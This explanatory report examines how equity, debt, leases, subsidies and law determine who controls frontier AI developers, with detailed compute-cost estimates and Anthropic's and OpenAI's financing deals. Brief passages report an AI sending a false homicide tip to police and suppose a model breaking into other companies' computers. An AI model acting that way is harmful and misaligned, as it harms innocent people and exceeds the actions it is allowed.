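# How financing shapes who can control frontier AI development

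## What does it mean to control a frontier AI developer?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and frontier developers are the organisations that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers depend on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models, which is expensive at this scale. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* puts AI infrastructure spending by the big US technology companies at about $420 billion in 2025, and projected worldwide AI investment at more than $1 trillion in 2026.

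People who put large sums into frontier AI development usually want a say in it. How much say they get, and over what, depends on the terms. A shareholder, a bank, a data centre's landlord and a government offering a subsidy can all help pay for the same AI model but get quite different powers over it.

### The decisions at stake

Controlling a frontier AI developer means controlling particular decisions. The important ones are what to train, how much to spend on safety, when to release a model or pause, whom to serve, and whether to sell the company, which can change who makes the other decisions.

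Several of these were in dispute in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model for more security work. Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If that is right, power over releases alone comes too late to address part of the risk, and anyone who wants to control a developer also needs some power over training.

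For now, the companies settle most of this themselves. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a largely hands-off federal government and a voluntary system in which developers police their own technology.

### Equity, debt and leases

A company that sells equity sells shares in itself. Shareholders are entitled to a fraction of whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, and they usually elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. A company that takes on debt promises fixed repayments, and its lenders get no votes. Under a lease, the company pays rent to use an asset that someone else owns. The owner may be a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one deal and borrows money to buy the chips or the building it leases out.

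All these contracts assign two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle their holder to a share of a company's profits or sale value. Control rights let their holder make or block the company's decisions through votes, board seats, vetoes or contract terms. Ordinary shares carry both, but a company can also issue classes of shares with unequal votes, as Anthropic has.

*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives an example in which the outcome depends on who has the right to decide, even though the split of the money stays the same. A founder holds 10 per cent of the cash-flow rights in a project and an investor holds 90 per cent. Closing the project now would save $200. Continuing it would give the founder satisfaction and reputation worth $100 to him, a "private benefit" that the investor cannot share. If the founder decides, the project continues, because by closing it he would gain $20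 but lose the $100 private benefit. If the investor decides, she closes it and gains $180.

The investor could pay the founder to give way, and any sum between $80 and $180 would leave both better off. It is harder for a founder to pay an investor to give way, because a founder with that much money would not have needed the investor. This is why it matters so much who holds control at the start.

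The distinction helps separate proposals that public debate tends to run together. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI through a state investment fund that could pay returns to citizens. At a hypothetical valuation of $2 trillion, 5 per cent of Anthropic would be worth $100 billion, but a fund holding that stake could still lose every shareholder vote. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own a half share in the large AI companies, which comes much closer to public ownership, meaning that a state or public body holds enough of an organisation to appoint those who run it. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) calls outright ownership "hard"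 nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft," and rejects both on the same grounds. This seems too quick as an account of who decides what, because a small stake mostly transfers money. Thierer's case is stronger as a worry about where such stakes lead, since the government would profit from companies it also regulates.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Votes and vetoes matter because no contract can cover everything. A bank that financed a data centre in 2023 might have specified the rent, repayments and insurance in detail, but not what should happen if the tenant's model started breaking into other companies' computers.

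Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm on gaps in contracts. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the rest. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. Residual control is therefore the right to decide whatever contracts and laws have left open. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a set number of copies from a printer and then finds that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover further runs, the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

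*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), illustrates the consequences with a power plant that sets up next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine can now charge heavily for switching to low-ash coal, because the plant has no other coal within easy reach. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The plant could have protected itself by building at an equal distance from several mines, or by buying the mine. But if the plant buys the mine, the mine's manager becomes an employee who needs permission to try out her ideas and must share the gains from them, so she has less reason to come up with any.

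Hart applies the same reasoning to public services, which a government can pay for without owning the provider. It can pay a private company to run a prison under a detailed contract on food, hygiene and health care. Such contracts leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of guards, so the operator can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards. A government that owns the prison can forbid this, though it gives up some of the private operator's drive to innovate. Hart and his co-authors conclude that the case for private maximum-security prisons is weak. Like guard quality, safety work at a frontier developer is hard to specify in advance and costs money, and much of the harm from skimping on it falls on outsiders. But innovation also matters more in AI than in prisons, so the theory offers support for both public and private ownership.

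Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as a single power, the power to exclude others from using it. They imagine a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is its only customer. For $100, the chef can learn a cuisine worth $240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both of the others and can expect a third of the $240. That is $80, less than the cost of learning, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement, because the skipper is replaceable, and can expect $120, which more than covers the cost. The chef therefore works in the interest of whoever controls access to the yacht. One can apply the example to AI development by replacing the yacht with a cluster of AI chips and the chef with researchers. Hart and Moore add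 that a firm can get a share of another firm's profits by contract, and needs to buy the other firm's assets only if it wants control over them.

The theory has weak points, at least one of which matters for AI. Hart notes that buying the mine does little good if its manager is indispensable, because she can demand concessions from the new owner by threatening to leave. A frontier developer whose key researchers could leave together is in a similar position, whoever owns its chips. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* raises another objection: taken literally, the Hart–Moore model explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Hart also came to doubt the theory's formal foundations. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could replace ownership with a contract in which one side reports its costs, the other may challenge the report, and whoever proves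 wrong pays a heavy fine. Hart knows of no one who has used such a contract, and concludes that real parties are not fully rational. Despite these objections, the practical point holds that contracts have gaps and somebody fills them.

### When control passes to the financier

In the cases so far, the same party holds control throughout. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992), control can pass from one party to another. The model has an entrepreneur with no money, who cares about profit and other things such as pursuing a vision, and a rich investor who cares only about profit.

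If closing the project would save only $80, instead of the $200 in the earlier example, the $100 benefit to the founder with his 10 per cent would exceed the loss from continuing. Continuing would then be better for the founder and investor together, but an investor in charge would close the project to save her $72. When the saving was $200, closing was better and a founder in charge would have wrongly continued, so neither of them should always be in charge. Aghion and Bolton's solution is to let control depend on events, so that the investor decides where profit matters most, the founder decides where the private benefit does, and the investor still expects to get her money back. In practice, the financier tends to take over when results are bad, because that is when a founder is most tempted to keep a failing company alive. Ordinary debt works the same way. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate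 Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, points out that the founder keeps control as long as the company pays, and the financier gains it on default.

Start-up finance fits the model fairly well. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, whose work Hart reviews in *Financial Contracting*, studied 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. Investors often gained control of the votes or the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level. If the company did very well, they kept their cash-flow rights but gave up most of their control. Hart notes that the model allows this pattern but doesn't require it, since a founder can also be the wrong person to run a company that has succeeded. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result needs an extra condition. Bolton concedes that "private benefits"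 is a vague notion and that finance directors have made little use of the theory.

Financial results determine when control of an AI developer passes to its financiers. A developer whose dangerous model sells well gives its financiers no occasion to step in. A developer that pauses for a year to make a model safe may miss its earnings targets, and control could then pass to the people with the strongest reason to end the pause. The economic model's measure of a good outcome doesn't address this problem, because it counts only the interests of the founder and the investor and leaves out harm to strangers.

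### Five routes to control

Ownership is the broadest route to control. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can choose the board, which appoints the management, and this gives them control over every decision that no one thought to specify in advance. But owners may have little control in practice. Hart observes that in a company with many small shareholders, anyone who challenged a bad board would bear the whole cost and get only a small part of the benefit, so few try.

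Lenders have narrower powers. Grossman and Hart note that a firm may need its lenders' permission to sell a machine that secures a loan. Otherwise, a lender's main threat is to seize the assets if the firm defaults, and the strength of that threat depends on what the assets would sell for at that point. AI chips make the threat weaker because they lose value much faster than the buildings that house them.

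Some parties gain influence by supplying an input the developer cannot do without, as the coal mine did. Governments can do this too. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) describes how the United States eased the United Arab Emirates' access to American AI chips in July 2026 and linked the change to Emirati promises to invest in American AI infrastructure. Yu also warns that paying for a data centre does not give the investor a say in how it is run, since financing and operating contracts settle who gets the capacity, who sets prices and who governs the data. Money is also an input, and a developer that must raise more next year has reason to please its investors whatever their voting rights. This may explain why, as the essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) charges, the founders of the two companies said they could be trusted to put humanity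 first but came to guard investor value instead.

A veto lets its holder block listed decisions but not initiate any. One version is the golden share, which gives a government a veto regardless of its economic stake. A veto works well for stopping the sale of a company but badly for safety spending, because it can't be used to increase a budget.

Finally, a government can use law to control a developer without investing in it. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional." President Trump had endorsed the voluntary system only weeks earlier. A government's purchasing power can add to the pressure. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to show how quickly regulatory and purchasing powers can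 turn into a fight over product design and market access. But laws have gaps, as contracts do, and a government cannot enforce its rules in a data centre if it cannot check what runs there.

### The argument to test

Many people suspect that the cost of frontier AI puts it beyond public control. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Frontier AI needs vast capital. The section "How much capital does frontier AI take?" tests this.
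2. Only a few private sources can supply it. "Where does the money come from, and is it running short?" examines those sources, and "Could a government afford to own a frontier AI developer?" asks whether the state could be another.
3. Whoever supplies the capital controls the developer. The tests are "Do investors and lenders gain control with their money?" for private finance, and "What control do state loans and guarantees bring?" and "What control do subsidies and government shareholdings bring?" for public money.
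4. So the public cannot control frontier AI.

The conclusion follows only if "whoever" in the third step means "whoever, and nobody else." If a public body can get control by veto, by law or by supplying compute, the public could still have a say in what the industry builds even if private capital dominates it. "What can a golden share block?" covers vetoes, and "What could publicly owned compute control?" covers compute. "What do railways and telephone networks show about public ownership?" covers earlier industries that also needed enormous capital, and "Who, then, can realistically control frontier AI development?" returns to the argument as a whole.

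## How much capital does frontier AI take?

The cost of frontier AI can mean any of four sums. A training run is the months-long computation that produces one model, and the most expensive so far have cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The cluster used for a run, including its linked chips and the buildings that house them, costs tens of billions at the largest sites. A leading developer's yearly compute bill, which also covers experiments and answering users' requests, is $40 billion to $50 billion. The whole industry's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, is close to $1 trillion a year. An organisation that can easily pay one of these sums may be unable to pay the next.

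### One run and the cluster beneath it

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of an AI training run over time, using estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The estimates include energy and amortise the hardware, counting only the part of the chips' working life that a run uses up.

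Researchers disagree about how fast this cost is rising. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 3.5 times a year. That roughly fits its other figures, since the computation in a frontier run has grown fivefold each year while a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year. But a tenfold rise in cost since early 2023 is only about a doubling each year. Secrecy may explain part of the gap, because developers have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025 and the data may be missing some expensive runs. If a run costs $500 million in mid-2026, its equivalent in mid-2030 would cost about $8 billion if costs double each year and about $75 billion if they grow 3.5 times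 a year.

Owning a cluster takes far more money than a training run costs. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a data centre's servers at about 24 per cent of their purchase price, which covers both their loss of value and a return for investors. At that rate, a run that occupies a cluster for five months costs about 10 per cent of the servers' price, and a three-month run costs 6 per cent, so the servers cost ten to seventeen times as much as the run.

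The gap is wider at the largest sites, because their owners built them for more than one run. The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Cluster prices have grown more slowly than the cost of runs. The hardware of the leading clusters became 1.9 times as expensive each year from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, so each one takes up more of a cluster's working life. Developers also spend more on research staff, whose pay adds to the cost of a model but not to the price of a cluster.

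### What a gigawatt costs each year

The industry measures its largest sites in gigawatts of electrical power. The best-known price per gigawatt comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. In August 2025, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he put it at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's equipment. A year later, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he put it at $60 billion, including $40 billion for Nvidia's equipment.

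A data centre's annual cost depends on how long its parts last, which varies widely. The lower figure consists of $35 billion for chips and networking and $15 billion for buildings and power supply. If the equipment lasts six years and the buildings twenty, the site loses about $6.6 billion of value a year. Epoch AI estimates that running costs, mainly electricity, add $0.9 billion a year. Epoch AI's annual rates, which include the return investors want, are 24 per cent of the price for the equipment and 13 per cent for the buildings.

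| Yearly cost | $50 billion site, loss of value only | $50 billion site, with a return to investors | $60 billion site, with a return to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | $5.8 billion | $8.4 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Buildings and power supply | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Running costs | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| **Total for 1 GW** | **$7.5 billion** | **$11.3 billion** | **$13.1 billion** |
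| **Total for 10 GW** | **$75 billion** | **$113 billion** | **$131 billion** |

Chips account for about three quarters of the yearly cost. To keep up, the owner of 10 GW would have to spend around $350 billion on new equipment about every six years, even with the land, substations and buildings already paid for. Most of the difference between the first two columns comes from the cost of capital, so the yearly cost depends heavily on who is lending and at what rate.

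OpenAI's spending gives a rough check on this figure. Its data centre capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If growth was steady, capacity averaged about 1.25 GW, which would cost about $14 billion at $11.3 billion per GW. Media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for that year at $16 billion, which would probably include some profit for the cloud companies.

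Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion up front for a typical gigawatt, and its model yields $8.5 billion a year, rising to $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven. Bu's *Nvidia's data centre costs soar* (in Chinese) reports that in June 2026 the brokerage Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion for a site with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin. Bernstein's yearly depreciation of $7.9 billion spreads that whole sum over six years, so it writes off the buildings as fast as the chips. Some of the spread between estimates comes from how a gigawatt is defined. Epoch AI has also estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of power reaching the servers, but about $30 billion per gigawatt drawn by the whole facility, since cooling and other overheads use some of the power. Huang did not specify which gigawatt he meant.

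The price per gigawatt has been rising, partly because memory chips are scarce. Bernstein expects memory and storage to make up $3.2 million of the $9.1 million price of a Vera Rubin rack. The rack can do 3.5 times as many calculations per second as its predecessor, so computation is getting cheaper even as an up-to-date data centre gets more expensive.

### A developer's bill and the industry's

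Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court in May 2026 that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The most expensive known training run cost roughly one per cent of sums this large. The price of a single run, which headlines often quote, is therefore a very poor guide to how much capital a frontier developer needs.

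Reports of OpenAI's spending plans for the rest of the decade cover different periods and items. Fortune reported in November 2025 that the company had signed up to $1.4 trillion in commitments to cloud and chip companies over eight years, extending past 2030. In February 2026, OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to The Manila Times (2026). Hess (2026) reported that the projection for the same period had risen to $750 billion by July. OODA Loop (2026) attributed the increase to new agreements with cloud providers.

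That same month, in a presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI put its spending on computing power and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Part of the increase since February may come from the inclusion of infrastructure, as Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The total averages $171 billion a year, which would pay for about 13 GW at the higher rate in the table.

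Contracts give a firmer total than projections do. Bernstein's tally of OpenAI's disclosed computing deals comes to $614 billion through 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to Yang (2026), in *Bernstein: OpenAI's compute spending may reach $614 billion by 2030* (in Chinese). The total assumes that every contract runs on schedule, but large projects can shrink. OpenAI and Oracle gave up nearly a gigawatt of planned expansion at Abilene, Texas, after OpenAI revised its forecasts, according to the magazine Palladium.

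Large cloud companies do most of the building. In February 2026, the big technology companies looked likely to spend $700 billion on data centres that year (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year*). By August, Nvidia expected the five largest cloud companies to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia sells to all five and has an interest in high forecasts, but it also sees their orders. Oracle forecasts about $70 billion of net cash capital expenditure in its 2027 financial year, according to Bao and Zhang's *OpenAI expects compute spending of $750 billion by 2030* (in Chinese). Epoch AI estimates total AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, about 3 per cent of US GDP.

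A developer can build a frontier model without matching that trillion. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's supply. The rest went to smaller AI companies, open models, and systems such as those that choose what appears in an Instagram feed.

### The cost of following

Three things make it much cheaper to stay a little behind the frontier than to be on it.

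A developer can rent a cluster instead of buying one, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of their compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which let it use a working site without waiting for construction. An organisation that wants only one model can rent a cluster for about a tenth of the tens of billions of dollars it would cost to buy one.

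Training also gets more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability to about a third each year. It cites DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that matched OpenAI's o1 at presumably a fraction of the cost. If these gains multiply with the 49 per cent yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A $500 million model would then cost about $110 million to reproduce after one year and $25 million after two.

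Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, remove even that cost. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. Someone still has to pay to train these models, but the budgets are apparently much smaller, since China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

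A government that can run a good model from last spring depends less on frontier developers as suppliers, much as the power plant in Hart's example would have been safer with several coal mines nearby. But this gives it no say over what those developers train next, and most of the disputed decisions are about that.

### The cost of leading

Staying at the frontier is still expensive. The leading developers also use the more efficient techniques and better chips, but they spend the savings on training larger models, so the cost of a frontier training run keeps rising even as the cost of any given capability falls. Even renting computing power requires large, long-term commitments. OpenAI's large cloud agreements typically run five to eight years, and those with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon alone total about $690 billion.

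Designing one's own chips saves more. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its equipment, so roughly $30 billion of the $40 billion it expects per gigawatt is gross profit. Google avoids paying much of this by using its own chips, and OpenAI has begun to do the same with a chip called Jalapeño. But only a company that buys chips on an enormous scale can spread the cost of designing them.

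Newcomers also face delays, because supply is short and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Nvidia expects shortages to last until at least early 2028, and rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A rival that secured $60 billion today would have its own gigawatt site in late 2028. If the leaders kept quadrupling their compute each year, they would have sixteen times as much by then.

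OpenAI and Anthropic may not be able to keep expanding their compute at their recent pace. They had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that at that pace they would use about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry does, and growing fourfold a year would require total capital expenditure to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. A slowdown would give others a chance to catch up, though the cost of doing so would reflect several years of very heavy spending.

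In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) forecast that a single training run in 2030 could need a 5 GW data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, more than any start-up, university or open-source group could raise. Two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since come close to that scale. Forecasters expect each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, although spread over many sites. Belfield did allow for companies in "compute partnerships" with the technology giants, and both companies fit that description well. The prediction that only a handful of organisations could compete has held up.

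Who can afford frontier AI therefore depends on which of the four sums we mean. Large companies in many industries, well-funded start-ups and most rich states can afford a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Far fewer can buy a gigawatt cluster for $50 billion to $60 billion. The big cloud companies can, and SpaceXAI has built one of comparable size. China plans to spend roughly $295 billion over five years on a state network of data centres, according to Palladium. That is about $59 billion a year, only slightly more than OpenAI's bill for 2026. The developers with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Google and Meta. Google and Meta can draw on large, profitable older businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to find outside money.

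## Where does the money come from, and is it running short?

Most of the money for frontier AI comes from the profits of a few large technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell shares and rent equipment that other companies have borrowed money to buy. None of these sources had run out by December 2026, but borrowing had become more expensive and investors had become choosier about which developer to back.

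### The cloud companies' own profits

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Google and Meta use part of this for their own models, and much of the rest reaches other developers as rented compute. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt at the end of March and had spent only $46 million on capital items that quarter. But it had promised to buy about $665 billion of goods and services, mostly rented computing. The cloud companies pay for the buildings and chips first and recover the money over many years.

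Their profits used to cover this easily. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than it took in, Google's parent Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. A $5.2 billion European fine explains part of Alphabet's shortfall. Even so, the credit rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

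Even the richest companies now use outside money. In June, Alphabet sought to raise $30 billion by selling shares and planned a further $40 billion programme, according to the Miami Herald. Meta owns 20 per cent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, so other investors must find about $33 billion. Meta will lease the finished sites. Shareholders are also less patient. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results, their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Slower growth in search advertising was part of the reason.

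### Shares, loans and suppliers' money

Any ranking of the remaining sources is rough because they overlap. A chip company that buys shares in OpenAI, for example, is both a supplier and a shareholder.

Private share sales have probably raised the most money. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so its new investors got about 14 per cent of the company. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*), which gave its new investors about 7 per cent. Their say in company decisions depends on the voting rights attached to their shares.

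In a public offering, a company sells shares on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, raised about $75 billion this way in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in November.

Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers, which negotiate the loans directly with the borrower. These lenders supplied much of the nearly $50 billion of debt that financed Anthropic's recent expansion. Nvidia and six financial firms announced a larger plan in August, for $500 billion of AI infrastructure, but had not invested any of it by 19 November, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI is trapped in growth* (2026, in Chinese).

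Suppliers invest because the money tends to come back to them as sales. Nvidia has put $30 billion into OpenAI. If OpenAI and its landlords spent all of it on Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would recover $22.5 billion at its gross margin of about 75 per cent, and it would still own the shares. Suppliers also guarantee other people's loans, which costs them nothing upfront. Huxiu reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio data centre that OpenAI is renting. Epoch AI calls this kind of help vendor-supported financing.

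### How Anthropic got its chips on credit

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement in detail. In November 2025 Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue, meaning current sales projected over a full year, was then less than $9 billion. It needed chips and buildings to put them in, and lenders financed the two separately.

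For the chips, the borrower is a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a group of lenders, including Blackstone and several global banks, that committed $34.5 billion to it. The vehicle uses the money to buy racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, with a total capacity of more than 1 GW, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

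The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. They are due to release roughly $24 billion by summer 2027.

Lenders had little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a bad year, so Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google produce TPUs, added a backstop. A backstop is a promise by a third party to cover part of a lender's loss if the borrower stops paying. It covers two of the three tranches, or layers, into which the vehicle divided its debt:

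| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom then covers any shortfall they have, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders get whatever is left.

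The gap of 2.75 percentage points in interest rates between A2 and B roughly measures the guarantee's value. Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit, because the A2 lenders also benefit from being repaid first. On $24 billion of debt, the guarantee saves at most $660 million a year in interest. Broadcom gets more chip sales in return for the guarantee.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. The loans range from $1.3 billion for the Abernathy site to $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc. Fluidstack, a company that supplies AI computing capacity, rents the sites and leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google promises to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

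Lake Mariner, one of the five, shows how the parties divide the risks. The developer, TeraWulf, has committed to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it is delivered, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice by five years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In exchange, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares. Even with Google's support, the $3.2 billion loan carries 7.75 per cent interest, which Epoch AI attributes to possible construction delays and the conditions on that support. The building lease also lasts twice as long as the chip lease, so there will need to be demand for the space after the lease on Anthropic's first TPUs ends.

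Little of this appears as Anthropic's own debt. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reported that the company had taken on $6.2 billion of debt. The TPU vehicle's debt appears in four other companies' filings, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors. But the lenders still depend on Anthropic's payments.

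Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a company with modest revenue, and many did so before its sales took off in 2026. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first in a series that could finance more than 20 GW of computing capacity for frontier developers by 2028.

The evidence is good on whether a developer can get equipment without paying up front, but weaker on whether lenders trust the developers themselves. Only the $4.5 billion B tranche, 13 per cent of the chip debt, went to Anthropic without a guarantee. The other chip lenders were mostly relying on Broadcom, and the building lenders on Google. Epoch AI also studied an unusually fast-growing borrower, whose annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the five months to May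 2026.

### Plenty for Anthropic, less for OpenAI

Anthropic had no trouble finding buyers when it went public in November. It planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and ended up selling 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. About 24 million of those shares came from existing shareholders, so Anthropic received roughly $79 billion before fees. The shares ended their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic also sold shares privately alongside the offering, and Huxiu puts the total at nearly $120 billion. The private buyers included Microsoft and the chip company AMD, according to the Chinese finance portal CFi, so some of the money again came from suppliers.

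The price has since moved a lot. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* figure of $1.4 trillion, slightly below the offer. By 4 December the shares were 45 per cent above the offer.

Even $79 billion doesn't last long at this scale. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next twelve months.

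OpenAI had more trouble raising money in the autumn. According to Huxiu, it wanted to raise $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue led the round, which people close to it described as a bridge to a public offering. By 6 November OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion, and it gave investors more time. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that in June the company was preparing for a public offering at a target valuation of $1 trillion. It now plans to list in 2027.

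Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below the company's own expectations. OpenAI expects its spending to exceed its income by $45 billion in 2026 and by another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure, first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), is about 80 per cent higher than the previous forecast.

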